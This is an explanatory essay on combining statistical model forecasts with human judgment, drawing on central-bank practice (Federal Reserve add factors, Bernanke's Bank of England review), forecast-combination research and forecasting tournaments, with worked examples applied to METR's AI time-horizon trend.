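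Economists also adjust for policy changes that a model handles badly. Federal Reserve staff disagreed with the older MPS model's account of how a multiyear budget plan would affect interest rates, because the model treated people's expectations too crudely.

Temporary events need a different correction. A model may forecast that the fall in output during a strike will last as long as an average fall. Suppose a tax rise adds 0.2 points to inflation for one quarter only. The inflation equation would carry 0.14 points into the second quarter, so the staff need an add factor of 0.2 in the first quarter and −0.14 in the second.

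### How staff and committees settle the numbers

According to Reifschneider and colleagues, the Federal Reserve's staff prepared their main forecast before each of the interest-rate committee's eight meetings a year. A coordinator sent out common assumptions about interest rates, taxes and oil prices, and specialists in consumption, investment, wages and other areas revised their own parts. The coordinator combined the parts into one forecast and sent it back for further revision until the numbers stopped changing. Committee members were free to disagree with the result. The staff did not build this forecast by applying add factors to a model, because they thought that would narrow their attention to one model.

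To check their forecast, the staff worked out which add factors the main model would need to reproduce it, and compared them with those from the automatic formula. In the invented equation, suppose inflation is at 2%, *g* is zero, and the staff forecast 2.5% for every future quarter. The implied add factor is 0.5 in the first quarter and 0.15 in every quarter after that, so the forecast assumes that the equation's own predictions will always be too low. The staff also checked whether their forecast fell inside the model's 70% range.

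At the Bank of England, policymakers approve the forecast. After inflation rose far more than the Bank had expected in 2021 and 2022, it asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes a five-to-six-week process in which staff update the previous forecast and the nine-member Monetary Policy Committee adds its own judgments. For example, members came to believe that high inflation was pushing up wages more strongly and for longer than the models allowed, so they raised the forecast paths of inflation and wages.

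The US recession of 1990–91 shows how hard it is to check the reason for a judgment. Many reports said that banks were unwilling to lend and that households and firms were cutting back to repair their finances, but the MPS model did not include either influence. To see how much each sector's residuals contributed to the weak growth, the staff reran the model with one sector's residuals set to zero at a time. Consumption residuals explained half a percentage point a year, and those for business equipment explained none, although firms often borrow to buy equipment. The consumption shortfall was mostly in services and nondurable goods, which people seldom buy on credit. The staff still gave some weight to tight credit, partly because of surveys of banks. Statisticians later cut their estimates of household wealth, and the lower estimates explained more of the weak spending. An adjustment for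 tight credit would have moved the forecast in the right direction even if tight credit was not the cause.

### Adjusted against unadjusted forecasts

In 1990 McNees, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, isolated the effect of adjustment by comparing four prominent forecasters' published forecasts with the unadjusted ones from the same models. The table shows how often the adjusted forecast was closer to the outcome. GNP is gross national product, a measure similar to GDP.

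| Variable | One quarter ahead | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term interest rates | 90% | 77% | 60% |
| Consumer prices | 76% | 72% | 61% |
| Price index for all of GNP | 59% | 72% | 85% |
| Unemployment rate | 60% | 48% | 50% |
| Real GNP | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Exports | 63% | 47% | 30% |
| Change in business inventories | 46% | 40% | 48% |
| Imports | 36% | 28% | 44% |
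| All 21 variables | 62% | 57% | 58% |

One quarter ahead, adjustment lowered the root mean squared error in 54 of the 71 combinations of forecaster and variable. It did so in 48 of them four quarters ahead and in 45 eight quarters ahead. This measure penalises large misses heavily, so the gains were not just many small ones offset by a few very large errors.

McNees treats the 62% as statistically secure because it rests on 841 forecasts. But those forecasts cover only 11 to 13 quarters, and an unexpected boom would affect consumption, profits and GNP at once, so they provide much less evidence than 841 independent forecasts would. For eight quarters ahead, he had only four to six overlapping forecasts per variable from each forecaster.

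He also measured whether the adjustments were the right size, using the ratio

*J* = (published forecast − model forecast) / (outcome − model forecast)

If the model forecasts 2%, the forecaster publishes 3% and the outcome is 2.4%, *J* is 2.5. The adjustment was in the right direction, but it increased the error from 0.4 to 0.6 points. An adjustment reduces the error when *J* is between 0 and 2, and removes it entirely when *J* is 1. In forecasts one quarter ahead, 26% of the adjustments went in the wrong direction and 11% overshot by enough to increase the error. In 54% of cases, a smaller adjustment or none would have been better.

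That is only slight evidence of overconfidence. Even ideal adjustments would be too large about half the time, because chance events push the outcome either way. McNees provided better evidence by calculating the best fixed weight for each forecaster's adjustments to each variable, where a weight of 1 means using the adjustment in full. For forecasts one quarter ahead, 32 weights were clearly below 1 and 13 were clearly above it, though he used a loose standard for "clearly". Two of the four forecasters did most of the overadjusting, and the other two improved their long-range forecasts at least as often as their short-range ones.

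McNees also compared four adjusted forecasts with two models whose makers did not adjust the results. One was a vector autoregression, which forecasts several variables from the recent values of all of them. The other was a model by the economist Ray Fair, based on economic theory. In the table, 80 means that the adjusted forecasts' average error was 80% of the model's, so figures above 100 mean the model was more accurate.

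| Variable | Autoregression: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters | Fair model: 1 quarter | 4 quarters | 8 quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price index for GNP | 84 | 51 | 47 | 103 | 88 | 82 |
| Real GNP | 90 | 107 | 83 | 99 | 109 | 136 |
| Unemployment rate | 80 | 107 | 128 | 68 | 74 | 97 |
| Treasury bill rate | 81 | 79 | 74 | 40 | 67 | 67 |

The autoregression forecasts are from 1980–89, and the Fair model forecasts are from 1983–89. At longer horizons, the adjusted forecasts' accuracy advantage shrank or disappeared for unemployment but grew for prices. Differences between the models could explain some of this. The rankings were also unstable. The autoregression's forecasts of business investment were the most accurate in the early 1980s and the least accurate in the late 1980s.

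### Knowing the present and forecasting the future

Short-term interest rates are available every day, while the models in McNees's comparison used quarterly data. A forecaster who adjusts the current quarter's rate is therefore partly using rates that have already been published. This knowledge also improves forecasts for later quarters, but not for long. In the inflation equation, a correction of 0.3 points to the current quarter shrinks to 0.1 points three quarters later and almost nothing after two years.

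To compare a model's skill with people's further ahead, a researcher can give the model the same knowledge of the present. *Evaluating UK point and density forecasts from an estimated DSGE model*, a Bank of England working paper, did this with COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model, re-estimating it for each quarter from 2000 to early 2013 on the data available at the time. According to *How did the Bank’s forecasts perform before, during and after the crisis?* (2015), a post on the Bank's staff blog, COMPASS's forecasts up to a year ahead were competitive with the committee's once it started from the staff's inflation forecasts for the next two quarters. Much of the committee's advantage on inflation therefore came from the starting point, which also reflected human judgment because the staff use their own judgment in short-term forecasts.

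Later comparisons also favour central banks, at least on inflation. *Learning from forecast errors*, a Bank of England paper (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), summarises several. In one, Coroneo found that the Bank's inflation forecasts consistently beat statistical models, but systematically beat outside forecasters only a year ahead. In another, Argiri and colleagues compared inflation forecasts since 2000 from the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of England with those of outside forecasters, and found the central banks' forecasts relatively accurate, particularly at short horizons. Outside forecasters also use judgment, so this comparison doesn't show how much judgment added to the Federal Reserve's models.

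### Writing a judgment into the model

A conditional forecast fixes the future path of one variable and uses the model to calculate the rest. If the staff believe that inflation will be 2.3% this quarter, they can constrain the model's future shocks to produce that figure. In a model with one equation, this is the same as an add factor. A model with many equations also revises unemployment, wages and interest rates, based on how they have usually moved when inflation was higher or lower than expected. The staff record their judgment as a single number, and anyone can rerun the model without it.

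A conditional forecast is a prediction only if the forecaster believes the condition. The Bank of England assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government will keep to its announced budget plans. If everyone expects the government to spend more than announced, markets may already expect higher interest rates as a result. The Bank's forecast then includes the higher rates but not the extra spending, so its growth forecast is too low.

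Entropic tilting works on a whole probability distribution. The forecaster states a view, such as a mean, and the method finds the distribution that has this mean and otherwise differs as little as possible from the model's. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to outcome *yᵢ*, the new probabilities *qᵢ* minimise

Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

and the solution is *qᵢ* proportional to *pᵢ*e^(*γyᵢ*), with *γ* chosen to give the stated mean. Suppose a model gives inflation rates of 1%, 2%, 3% and 4% an equal chance, so that its mean is 2.5%, and a forecaster believes the mean is 3%. Tilting changes the four probabilities to 12%, 18%, 28% and 42%. The forecaster can also state a view about the spread or the skew (how lopsided the risks are), and a researcher can test each view separately.

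Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021), in *Does judgment improve macroeconomic density forecasts?*, used tilting in this way on forecasts of British growth and inflation. They defined judgment as the difference between professional forecasters' distributions and those of statistical models. Judgments about the central forecast tended to improve the probability forecasts at short horizons, which fits the evidence that forecasters know the present well, but not all judgments helped. Tilting a model to the average forecast of euro-area forecasters makes it more accurate, but tilting it to their spread makes it worse. This weakness is similar to that of the technology experts whose ranges were too narrow.

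### What Bernanke found and what the Bank changed

Bernanke found that COMPASS had lost much of its influence on the forecast. The staff used it mostly to combine the results of other models and judgments, and no longer used it to predict the effects of interest rates, a central part of the forecast. One of its faults was that its forecasts tended to return inflation to the 2% target too quickly.

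His main criticism of judgment was that it hid such faults. The staff started each quarter's forecast from the last one, and the committee's judgments usually stayed in and accumulated, although the staff kept records of them. Suppose a committee adds 0.2 points a quarter to the invented equation in each of three successive rounds and never removes any of it. The add factor is then 0.6, which eventually raises inflation by two points. Although each addition looks small, half of the inflation forecast ends up coming from judgment.

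Bernanke recommended that staff identify large errors and their sources, and regularly examine any variable whose forecast consistently depends on judgment. He also recommended replacing or thoroughly revamping COMPASS, publishing alternative scenarios, and dropping the Bank's fan charts, which show a widening range around the forecast.

Bernanke's review of the Bank of England's forecasting did not show that judgment caused the inflation misses. Other central banks and British forecasters did about as badly, and Bank staff estimate that energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine account for roughly half of the shortfall in the forecasts from late 2021. The case for his reforms is that nobody could easily tell how much of the rest came from judgment.

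The Bank can now investigate this better. In January 2026 it published a forecast evaluation report and released its evaluation software to the public. According to Abiry and colleagues, the software compares the published forecasts with an unadjusted version of COMPASS, a vector autoregression and two simpler rules, all run on the data available at the time. The Bank has also rebuilt COMPASS to treat energy better. It now starts its published forecast from a staff proposal that most of the committee accept as a reasonable baseline, and puts less emphasis on making the forecast the members' best collective judgment.

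The difference between the unadjusted run and the published forecast still does not isolate the effect of judgment, because the published forecast also draws on other models. The staff also improved how COMPASS treats energy after seeing the 2022 price shock, so the new version has an advantage in any test that includes that year, even on the original data.

### Keeping the same records for a technology forecast

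An add factor has a more lasting effect on a technology trend than on inflation. In a random walk with drift, like the one fitted earlier to METR's series, an add factor is extra growth in one month, and nothing pulls the series back to a target. Adding 0.2 doublings in one month raises every later forecast by 15%, and adding 0.2 every month from 20 April to the end of 2026 raises the forecast of the 80% time horizon from 6 hours to about 19. A forecaster therefore has to record whether she is changing the level once or changing the growth rate. Knowing the current value also helps more than in the inflation equation, because a correct starting value improves the forecast at every horizon.

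The Federal Reserve's check with implied add factors also works for technology forecasts. The expert panel's median of 3.4 hours implies an add factor of about −0.1 doublings every month. The latest misses were in the opposite direction, since METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was above the 131-day trend. A forecaster can still defend a number below the trend, but she needs to explain why the misses will change sign.

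To learn from the result, the forecaster should save the unadjusted forecast and a new version after each change. Suppose she updates the trend after METR's 8 May reading, then lowers it because she expects reinforcement learning to level off on 1 September, and the year ends with a record of 7 hours.

| Version | Forecast for 31 December | Miss in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Trend rule on 20 April | 6 hours | 0.22 too low |
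| Same rule after the May reading, keeping half the jump | 8 hours | 0.19 too high |
| Adjusted for a slowdown from 1 September | 6.4 hours | 0.13 too low |

Her adjustment has a *J* of about 1.7, so it was too large but still helped. If she had saved only the April trend and her final forecast, she would have seen a change from 6 hours to 6.4, concluded that her judgment hardly mattered, and credited it with information that came from METR. The fair comparison is between her final forecast and the unadjusted rule run on the same day's data.

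## Averaging model forecasts and human forecasts by formula

Central bankers see the model's forecast before they decide how much to adjust it, so it is hard to know what they would have forecast without it. Mechanical combination keeps the model and human forecasts separate until the formula merges them.

### The best weight

In 1969 Bates and Granger worked out the best weights for two forecasts. Their paper started a large literature, which Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review. The formula assumes that both forecasts are unbiased, meaning that each one's errors average zero. Let *σ*₁ be the standard deviation of the model's errors, *σ*₂ that of the judge's errors, and *ρ* the correlation between them, which is positive when the two tend to miss in the same direction. If the model gets weight *w* and the judge gets 1 − *w*, the variance of the combined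 error is

*w*²*σ*₁² + (1 − *w*)²*σ*₂² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*ρσ*₁*σ*₂

which is smallest when

*w* = (*σ*₂² − *ρσ*₁*σ*₂) / (*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² − 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

Measuring errors in doublings makes sense for a series like METR's. Suppose the model's typical error is 1.0 doubling, the judge's is 1.5, and the correlation is 0.3. The best weight on the model is (2.25 − 0.45) / (1 + 2.25 − 0.9), or about 0.77, and the combined error is about 0.93 doublings. The judge is much less accurate than the model, but she still improves the forecast because her errors have partly different causes.

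Equal weights give an error of about 1.02, slightly worse than the model alone. At this correlation, an equal-weight average beats the better forecaster only if the other forecaster's error is less than about 1.46 times the better one's. If the correlation is 0.7, the limit falls to 1.17.

The formula can also give one of the forecasts a negative weight, which happens in this example when the correlation passes two-thirds. At 0.8 the model's weight is 1.24 and the judge's is −0.24, so a trend forecast of 6 hours and a judge's forecast of 3.4 would combine to 6.9, which is higher than either. This is correct if the correlation really is 0.8, because the gap between the two forecasts then helps to estimate the error they share, but few forecasters know the correlation that precisely.

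### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, forecasters have to estimate the error sizes and the correlation from past cases. With ten cases from the example above, the estimated weight would typically fall between 0.55 and 0.98. Researchers have repeatedly found that equal weights do as well as or better than estimated ones, a result called the forecast combination puzzle. One of Wang and colleagues' examples is the M4 competition, where a plain equal-weights combination came third on yearly series.

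The last column of the table gives the number of past cases needed before estimated weights should beat equal ones, assuming normally distributed errors that are independent from case to case. The model's error is fixed at 1.0 doubling and the correlation at 0.3.

| Judge's error | Best weight on model | Error with best weight | Error with equal weights | Past cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
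| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 | Never |
| 1.2 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 1.02 | 8 |
| 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 4 |

When the two forecasters are about equally good, the best weights are close to equal, so estimating them gains almost nothing. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) attributes this explanation of the forecast combination puzzle to Smith and Wallis. When one forecaster is much worse, a handful of cases is enough to show it. These counts are optimistic because the pattern of errors may change over time. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists such changes as a likely reason that estimated weights perform erratically.

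Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023) offer a different explanation in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*. They argue that the usual tests often have too little power to detect the advantage of better weights, so studies that find no difference favour equal weights by default. If they are right, the puzzle comes partly from how researchers build and test combinations. But a forecaster with five past cases would also struggle to detect that advantage, and so gains little from knowing that better weights exist.

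A compromise is to estimate the weights but pull them towards a sensible starting point. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (Su, Guo and Zhang, 2026) does this by penalizing departures from prior weights. The method also gives less weight to forecasts far from the consensus. It beat the paper's chosen benchmarks on Walmart sales and American economic indicators. With only one model and one judge, the consensus adjustment cannot help, since the two forecasts are equally far from their midpoint.

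### Averaging the METR forecasts

The trend forecast for METR's record 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 6 hours, and the expert panel's median was 3.4 hours. With equal weights, their average is about 4.5 hours on a logarithmic scale (the square root of 6 × 3.4) and 4.7 hours on an ordinary scale. The logarithmic average is more suitable because errors in this series are proportional. It rises to about 5.3 hours if the trend forecast gets the weight of 0.77 from the invented example.

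There are too few past cases to estimate a real weight. A question asked once a year would take eight years to produce the eight cases in the table.

The average of 4.5 hours is more accurate than the trend forecast only if the record ends the year below about 5.2 hours, and more accurate than the panel's forecast only if the record ends above about 3.9 hours. If the record ends at 8 hours, both forecasts are too low, and the average is less accurate than the trend forecast. Averaging works best when the outcome falls between the two forecasts, because their errors then cancel. Wang and colleagues note that outcomes rarely fall between forecasts, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods.

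### Averaging and correcting a biased judge

If the model's forecasts are unbiased and the judge's are too low by *b* on average, the combined forecast is too low by (1 − *w*)*b* on average, where *w* is the model's weight. The panel's median was 0.82 doublings below the trend. If that whole gap is the panel's bias, equal weights make the combined forecast of 4.5 hours too low by 0.41 doublings, or about a quarter. If the trend itself is half a doubling too low, the combined forecast is 0.91 doublings too low.

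A forecaster can try to remove the bias instead. Theil's method, from the 1960s, fits a regression to a judge's record,

outcome = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × forecast

and puts each new forecast through the fitted line. A positive *β*₀ corrects forecasts that are always too low by the same amount, and a *β*₁ above 1 corrects a judge who expects too little change. If a panel's past forecasts had contained 70% of the doublings that followed, *β*₁ would be 1.43, and its 1.18 doublings for the METR question would become 1.69, or 4.8 hours.

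*Bias–Variance Aware Integration of Judgmental Forecasts and Statistical Models* (Blanc, 2016) collects trials of this correction method, with mixed results. Correction cut the squared error of one expert's forecasts of an economic indicator by nearly 25%. But in a study of four American economic series with clear trends, it substantially increased the error on all four. This suggests it could also do badly on technology series, which have strong trends too. Correcting forecast growth rates instead of levels would probably be safer.

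In *Correct or combine?*, Goodwin (2000) tested both correcting human forecasts and averaging them with a statistical model's. According to Blanc, correction made sales forecasts more accurate at two of the three companies Goodwin studied, though the gain was statistically significant at only one. Averaged forecasts were more accurate than either the company's or the model's alone at both companies where he tried averaging. In an experiment with 16 students, the average was more accurate than the students' own forecasts, but it was more accurate than the model's only in periods with special events that only the students knew about.

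Correction also depends on the bias staying the same. Goodwin (1997), in *Adjusting judgemental extrapolations using Theil's method and discounted weighted regression*, points out that the method can make forecasts worse by correcting a bias that no longer exists, and suggests giving recent forecasts more weight. In the AI Digest's survey for 2025, the bias varied widely between measures. The median forecaster expected between 44% and 177% of the actual rise, with a middle value of 84%. Dividing every expected rise by 0.84 would have brought three of the six forecasts closer and moved the other three further away, even though the 0.84 was calculated from the actual results.

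### Counting the trend twice

The formula assumes the judge made her forecast without the model, so it gives the model too much weight if she has already used it. Suppose her private estimate is 3.4 hours. She sees the trend forecast of 6, moves halfway toward it on a logarithmic scale, and reports 4.5. Averaging 4.5 with the trend forecast on the same scale gives 5.2 hours, and the trend's weight is 75% rather than the apparent 50%.

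Giving the model 75% of the weight is not always harmful. That was almost exactly the right weight in the worked example, and forecasters who neglect growth may benefit from an extra push towards the trend. But nobody knows the real weights. Someone who wants equal weights and knows that the judge has already moved halfway to the model's forecast should use her number as it is.

Many members of the expert panel had probably seen METR's published chart before they answered, so their 3.4-hour estimate may already reflect part of the trend. A forecaster who can choose her judges should ask for their numbers before showing them the model's forecast. Armstrong and Collopy (1998), in *Integration of Statistical Methods and Judgment for Time Series Forecasting*, recommend that the weights also be settled before anyone sees the statistical forecast, so that people can't choose weights that favour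 a result they like.

### Gains on real forecasts

The best-known result comes from *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990), which compared simple models with managers' forecasts in five business situations covering fashion catalogue sales and coupon redemption rates. An equally weighted average of the model's and manager's forecasts outperformed both in every situation. On average, it explained 16% more of the variation in outcomes than the better of the two, which is a demanding comparison because nobody knows in advance which will be better. But explained variation can be high even when every forecast is too low, so the result may not show that averaging removed any bias.

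Averaging produced smaller gains in Armstrong and Collopy's reanalysis of a study of earnings forecasts for 96 firms. The table shows how much each average reduced the percentage error compared with the typical forecast it included.

| Forecasts averaged | Cut in error |
|---|---|
| Judgmental and statistical | 5.2% |
| Two statistical | 2.1% |
| Two judgmental | 0.6% |

The pattern fits the theory, because a person and a model share fewer errors than two people or two models do. However, the absolute error of the average of two forecasts is never larger than the mean of their absolute errors, so a gain of this kind is almost guaranteed and doesn't show that the average beat the better forecast.

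People do worse than a formula when they combine forecasts in their heads. In *The Accuracy of Combining Judgemental and Statistical Forecasts*, Lawrence, Edmundson and O'Connor (1986) found, across 68 monthly series, that averaging was far better than unsystematic combination by judgment. Armstrong and Collopy cite an experiment in which people gave too much weight to their own first forecast, even after learning how inaccurate it was.

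Epidemics are more like AI progress than catalogue sales are, because case numbers can also double quickly. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2022) compared forecasts from a crowd of researchers and volunteers with those from an ensemble of models submitted to a public forecasting hub. For forecasts two weeks ahead, the crowd's error score was 11% lower than the ensemble's for cases but 26% higher for deaths, and the crowd was overconfident. The difference may be because deaths follow cases with a delay that a model can learn, while cases depend more on changes in behaviour and policy.

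*Chimeric forecasting* (McAndrew, Codi and colleagues, 2022) combined model and human forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths in the United States in the first half of 2021. Adding human forecasts to the models improved predictions of cases and made little difference for deaths. Six months of one epidemic is modest evidence, but both studies found that human forecasts helped most in predicting cases.

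### Language models as an added forecaster

A language model can supply a third forecast at almost no cost. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, tested whether it helps on 4,974 yes-or-no questions that already had a forecast from a prediction market, a crowd or a statistical model. They used the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result. After recalibration, the best of four language models scored 25% worse than the existing forecasts. But combining all four with the existing forecasts improved on the existing forecasts alone by 3.4% (95% interval 1.8 to 4.9%).

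Their algebra explains how a worse forecaster can help. Let *g* be the existing probability, *f* the language model's, and *y* the outcome. The adjusted forecast is *g* + *λ*(*f* − *g*), and the best *λ* is

*λ* = −E[(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*)] / E[(*f* − *g*)²]

where E means the average over many questions. The language model gets a positive weight if it tends to be above the existing forecast when that forecast is too low and below it when it is too high. Its own accuracy matters only through this relation.

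Adding language models to an average of simple statistical models improved the forecasts by 2.7% on 520 questions about data series. The gain was 4.7% for American economic data and about zero for weather and share prices. When language models were combined with market or crowd forecasts, their total weight averaged 0.20 where few people took part and 0.03 where many did. If a market forecast is 70% and every language model's forecast is 55%, a weight of 0.20 lowers the combined forecast to 67%, and a weight of 0.03 leaves it almost unchanged.

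Tiwari and colleagues also measured the effect of double counting. Giving a language model the existing forecast first improved the model's own accuracy but reduced its value to the combination by 53%, as its forecasts became more like the ones they were meant to complement.

On 1,173 later questions, the gain was about the same size, but the interval included zero, so the gain is uncertain on new questions. The language models could not search for news and were far from the strongest of 2026, so better ones might add more. They also made their forecasts after the events, so there is some risk that their training data contained the answers. Averaging is untested on forecasts of continuous quantities, such as METR's record.

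For yes-or-no decisions without a record to learn from, voting is an alternative. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI system decide separately, with a second person deciding only if they disagree. On six data sets, two of them about geopolitical forecasting, this procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28 to 44% fewer human decisions. Their analysis shows that, like the weighting formula, the procedure most easily beats both people and machine when the two are similarly accurate and their errors are weakly correlated.

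### Averaging whole distributions

There are several ways to average forecasters' probability distributions, and they can produce very different forecasts. Suppose one person expects METR's record to stall near 2 hours and another expects it to reach about 8 hours, each with a spread of a factor of 1.2 either way. All three methods in the table weight the two forecasts equally and give a median of 4 hours.

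| Method | Procedure | Chance of a record between 3.3 and 4.8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | At each number of hours, take the mean of the two chances of exceeding it | 0.3% |
| Average the quantiles | Take the midpoint of the two medians, of the two 90th percentiles, and so on, on a logarithmic scale | 68% |
| Average the log odds | At each number of hours, average ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) and convert back | 97% |

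Only averaging the probabilities preserves both scenarios. It gives the same result as a scenario mixture that weights each person's forecast by one half. The other two methods put most of the probability in a region that both people consider almost impossible, so they are a poor choice when the two disagree about which of two futures will happen.

Averaging quantiles is more suitable when both forecasters expect the same kind of future and differ about the numbers. Two forecasters who expect steady growth, with medians of 5 and 7 hours, probably want a single range around 6. Averaging their probabilities instead makes the range somewhat wider, which is useful if each is overconfident.

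Averaging log odds gives more influence to the forecast closest to certainty. The trend forecast implies about a 19% chance of a record above 10 hours. If the panel's median of 3.4 hours came with an invented spread of a factor of 1.5, the panel's forecast would imply a 0.4% chance. Averaging the two probabilities gives 10%, while averaging their log odds gives 3%. The lower figure is right only if the panel has good grounds for being so sure, and experts' ranges for technology are often too narrow.

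Averaging forecasts cannot add up independent evidence. If two people start from even odds and independent evidence brings each of them to 80%, the correct combined probability is 94%. Each person's odds are 4 to 1, and multiplying them gives 16 to 1. Every method in the table gives 80%, which would be right if both people had read the same report.

### When to average and when to adjust

Averaging suits a forecaster who has a general view of the subject but no specific new information. Her forecast rests on many small considerations that she can't measure individually, and a formula keeps her from giving that forecast too much weight. Equal weights are a good default, and Armstrong and Collopy recommend them especially for uncertain or unstable series. Harvey (2005), in *Relative Merits of Different Ways of Combining Judgment with Statistical Forecasts*, advises averaging the two forecasts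 instead of combining them by judgment.

In *Bringing judgment into combination forecasts*, Sanders and Ritzman (1995) found that forecasts from people who knew the business improved a combination more than forecasts from people trained in statistics did. The statistically trained forecasters probably saw little in the data that the model had missed.

Adjusting the model's forecast is better than averaging when the judge knows of a specific event, because an average dilutes her information. For example, if she knows that a stronger model has already passed METR's tests, she could set the starting value for METR's record and leave the growth rate mostly to the trend, since experts tend to know the present better than the future.

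A forecast can use both adjustment and averaging if the adjustment comes first. News that a record model will appear in mid-December raises the trend forecast to 7.7 hours and, by the same factor, raises the judge's forecast from 3.4 hours to about 4.4. If both forecasts include the news, their average is 5.8 hours. If only the judge's forecast includes it, the average is 5.1 hours and reflects half of the news's effect.

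## Should forecasting tournaments show trend lines by default?

Averaging human and model forecasts by formula works best when people forecast without seeing the model. Showing a trend line on every question page loses this separation but may improve each person's forecast. The closest test of this approach is the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, which IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran in 2019.

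### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

*Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes what one team in a forecasting competition learned from its platform, SAGE. From April to November 2019, 1,085 people forecast 398 questions on subjects such as exchange rates, oil prices, flu cases and battle deaths. The team randomly assigned 547 paid participants to three groups. The first saw charts of past data. The second also saw a forecast from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts a series from its own past. The third saw both and could change the model and the data it used. The competition's organisers ran a separate group of 538 people on a different platform, without charts or model forecasts.

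The table gives Brier scores, standardised so that the scores on each question have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower is better, and a quarter of the scores were better than the figure in the last column.

| Group | Average | Median | 25th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charts (separate platform) | −0.021 | −0.259 | −0.486 |
| Charts | 0.051 | −0.156 | −0.472 |
| Charts and model forecast | 0.039 | −0.198 | −0.537 |
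| Charts and adjustable model | 0.002 | −0.196 | −0.508 |

Adding the model forecast to the charts improved the median by 0.04 standard deviations and the 25th percentile by 0.07. These gains are small partly because charts and model forecasts existed for only 177 of the 398 questions. Letting people change the model made little difference, and they rarely did.

Benjamin and colleagues conclude that model forecasts help skilled forecasters but not average ones. On questions with charts, skilled forecasters who saw the model scored −0.618, compared with −0.545 in the organisers' group. But the skilled forecasters seem to be just those with the best scores in the same competition. Scores were also more spread out in the group that saw the model (a standard deviation of 1.14, against 0.99 with charts alone). A wider spread improves the best quarter's scores even if the display doesn't improve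 skill.

Tournaments usually publish a pooled forecast, so the effect on the pool matters more than the effect on individual forecasters. Pools of people who could see model forecasts had Brier scores 6% better than pools of people who couldn't. Adding the model's forecasts to the pool by formula improved scores by a further 2 to 3%. Neither gain was statistically significant on its own.

The competition's main result was larger, but it is little evidence about the effect of the display. SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.3065, about 10% better than the organisers' best score of 0.3398. It pooled forecasts from both platforms, so it drew on about twice as many people. The team estimated that its pooling method alone accounted for 31% of the gap. Adding the SAGE participants brought this to 97%, and including the models' own forecasts accounted for the rest.

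### How much weight people gave the model

*Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) estimates how far a statistical model moved people's forecasts, using data from unpaid volunteers in an earlier season of SAGE. One group saw historical charts, and the other also saw an ARIMA forecast with a 95% range. Nobody had recorded what the second group would have forecast without the model, so the researchers used the first group's forecasts as a stand-in. They looked for the weight that best explained the difference between the groups. On average, people put 86% of the weight on their own view and 14% on the model.

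If everyone moves 14% of the way towards the same number, the variance of their forecasts should shrink to 0.86², or 74%, of its original size. The actual variance fell from 0.073 to 0.052, or to 71%. So even a small weight on a shared forecast noticeably narrows the range of opinion.

Showing forecasters a model's prediction can slow their move towards the correct answer. On one question, about the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the US dollar on 29 June 2018, people with and without the model made similar forecasts at first. Later, those without it moved towards the correct answer, while those who saw it stayed closer to its forecast. Abeliuk and colleagues chose this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

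The researchers also split people by their skill on 126 separate questions, which avoids the circularity in the 2019 comparison. With other factors held equal, the better half gave the model about 15% of the weight and the weaker half about 7%. The better half also relied on the model more when it was more accurate than most people. The weaker half hardly made that distinction and was more inclined to trust the model when it agreed with them.

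Giving one's own view 86% of the weight was not necessarily a mistake. The models were about as accurate as the people, and in the researchers' simulations the gains from trusting good models roughly balanced the losses from trusting bad ones. People who had studied the chart may also have already included much of the trend in their own forecasts.

But a 14% weight does little to correct a biased crowd. On the METR question, a forecaster with a private estimate of 3.4 hours who moves 14% of the way towards the trend's 6 hours, on a logarithmic scale, reports only 3.7 hours.

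### Taking advice from an algorithm

Laboratory experiments have found much larger weights. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to use a formula that forecasts better than they do, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested a remedy on 288 people who predicted the mathematics test rankings of 20 students. The participants could use a statistical model, which they knew missed by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and their accuracy improved.

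A fourth group saw the model's forecasts and used them as they liked, much as in a tournament with a default display. Their answers were 8.2 percentiles from the model's on average, compared with 18.7 for people who forecast without seeing the model, so the display reduced the average distance by about 56%.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured the same thing directly. They recorded a first estimate, gave advice, recorded a second estimate, and calculated

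weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. People who believed the advice came from an algorithm gave it a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who believed it came from other people. But the preference for algorithms weakened when people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who made forecasts regularly relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

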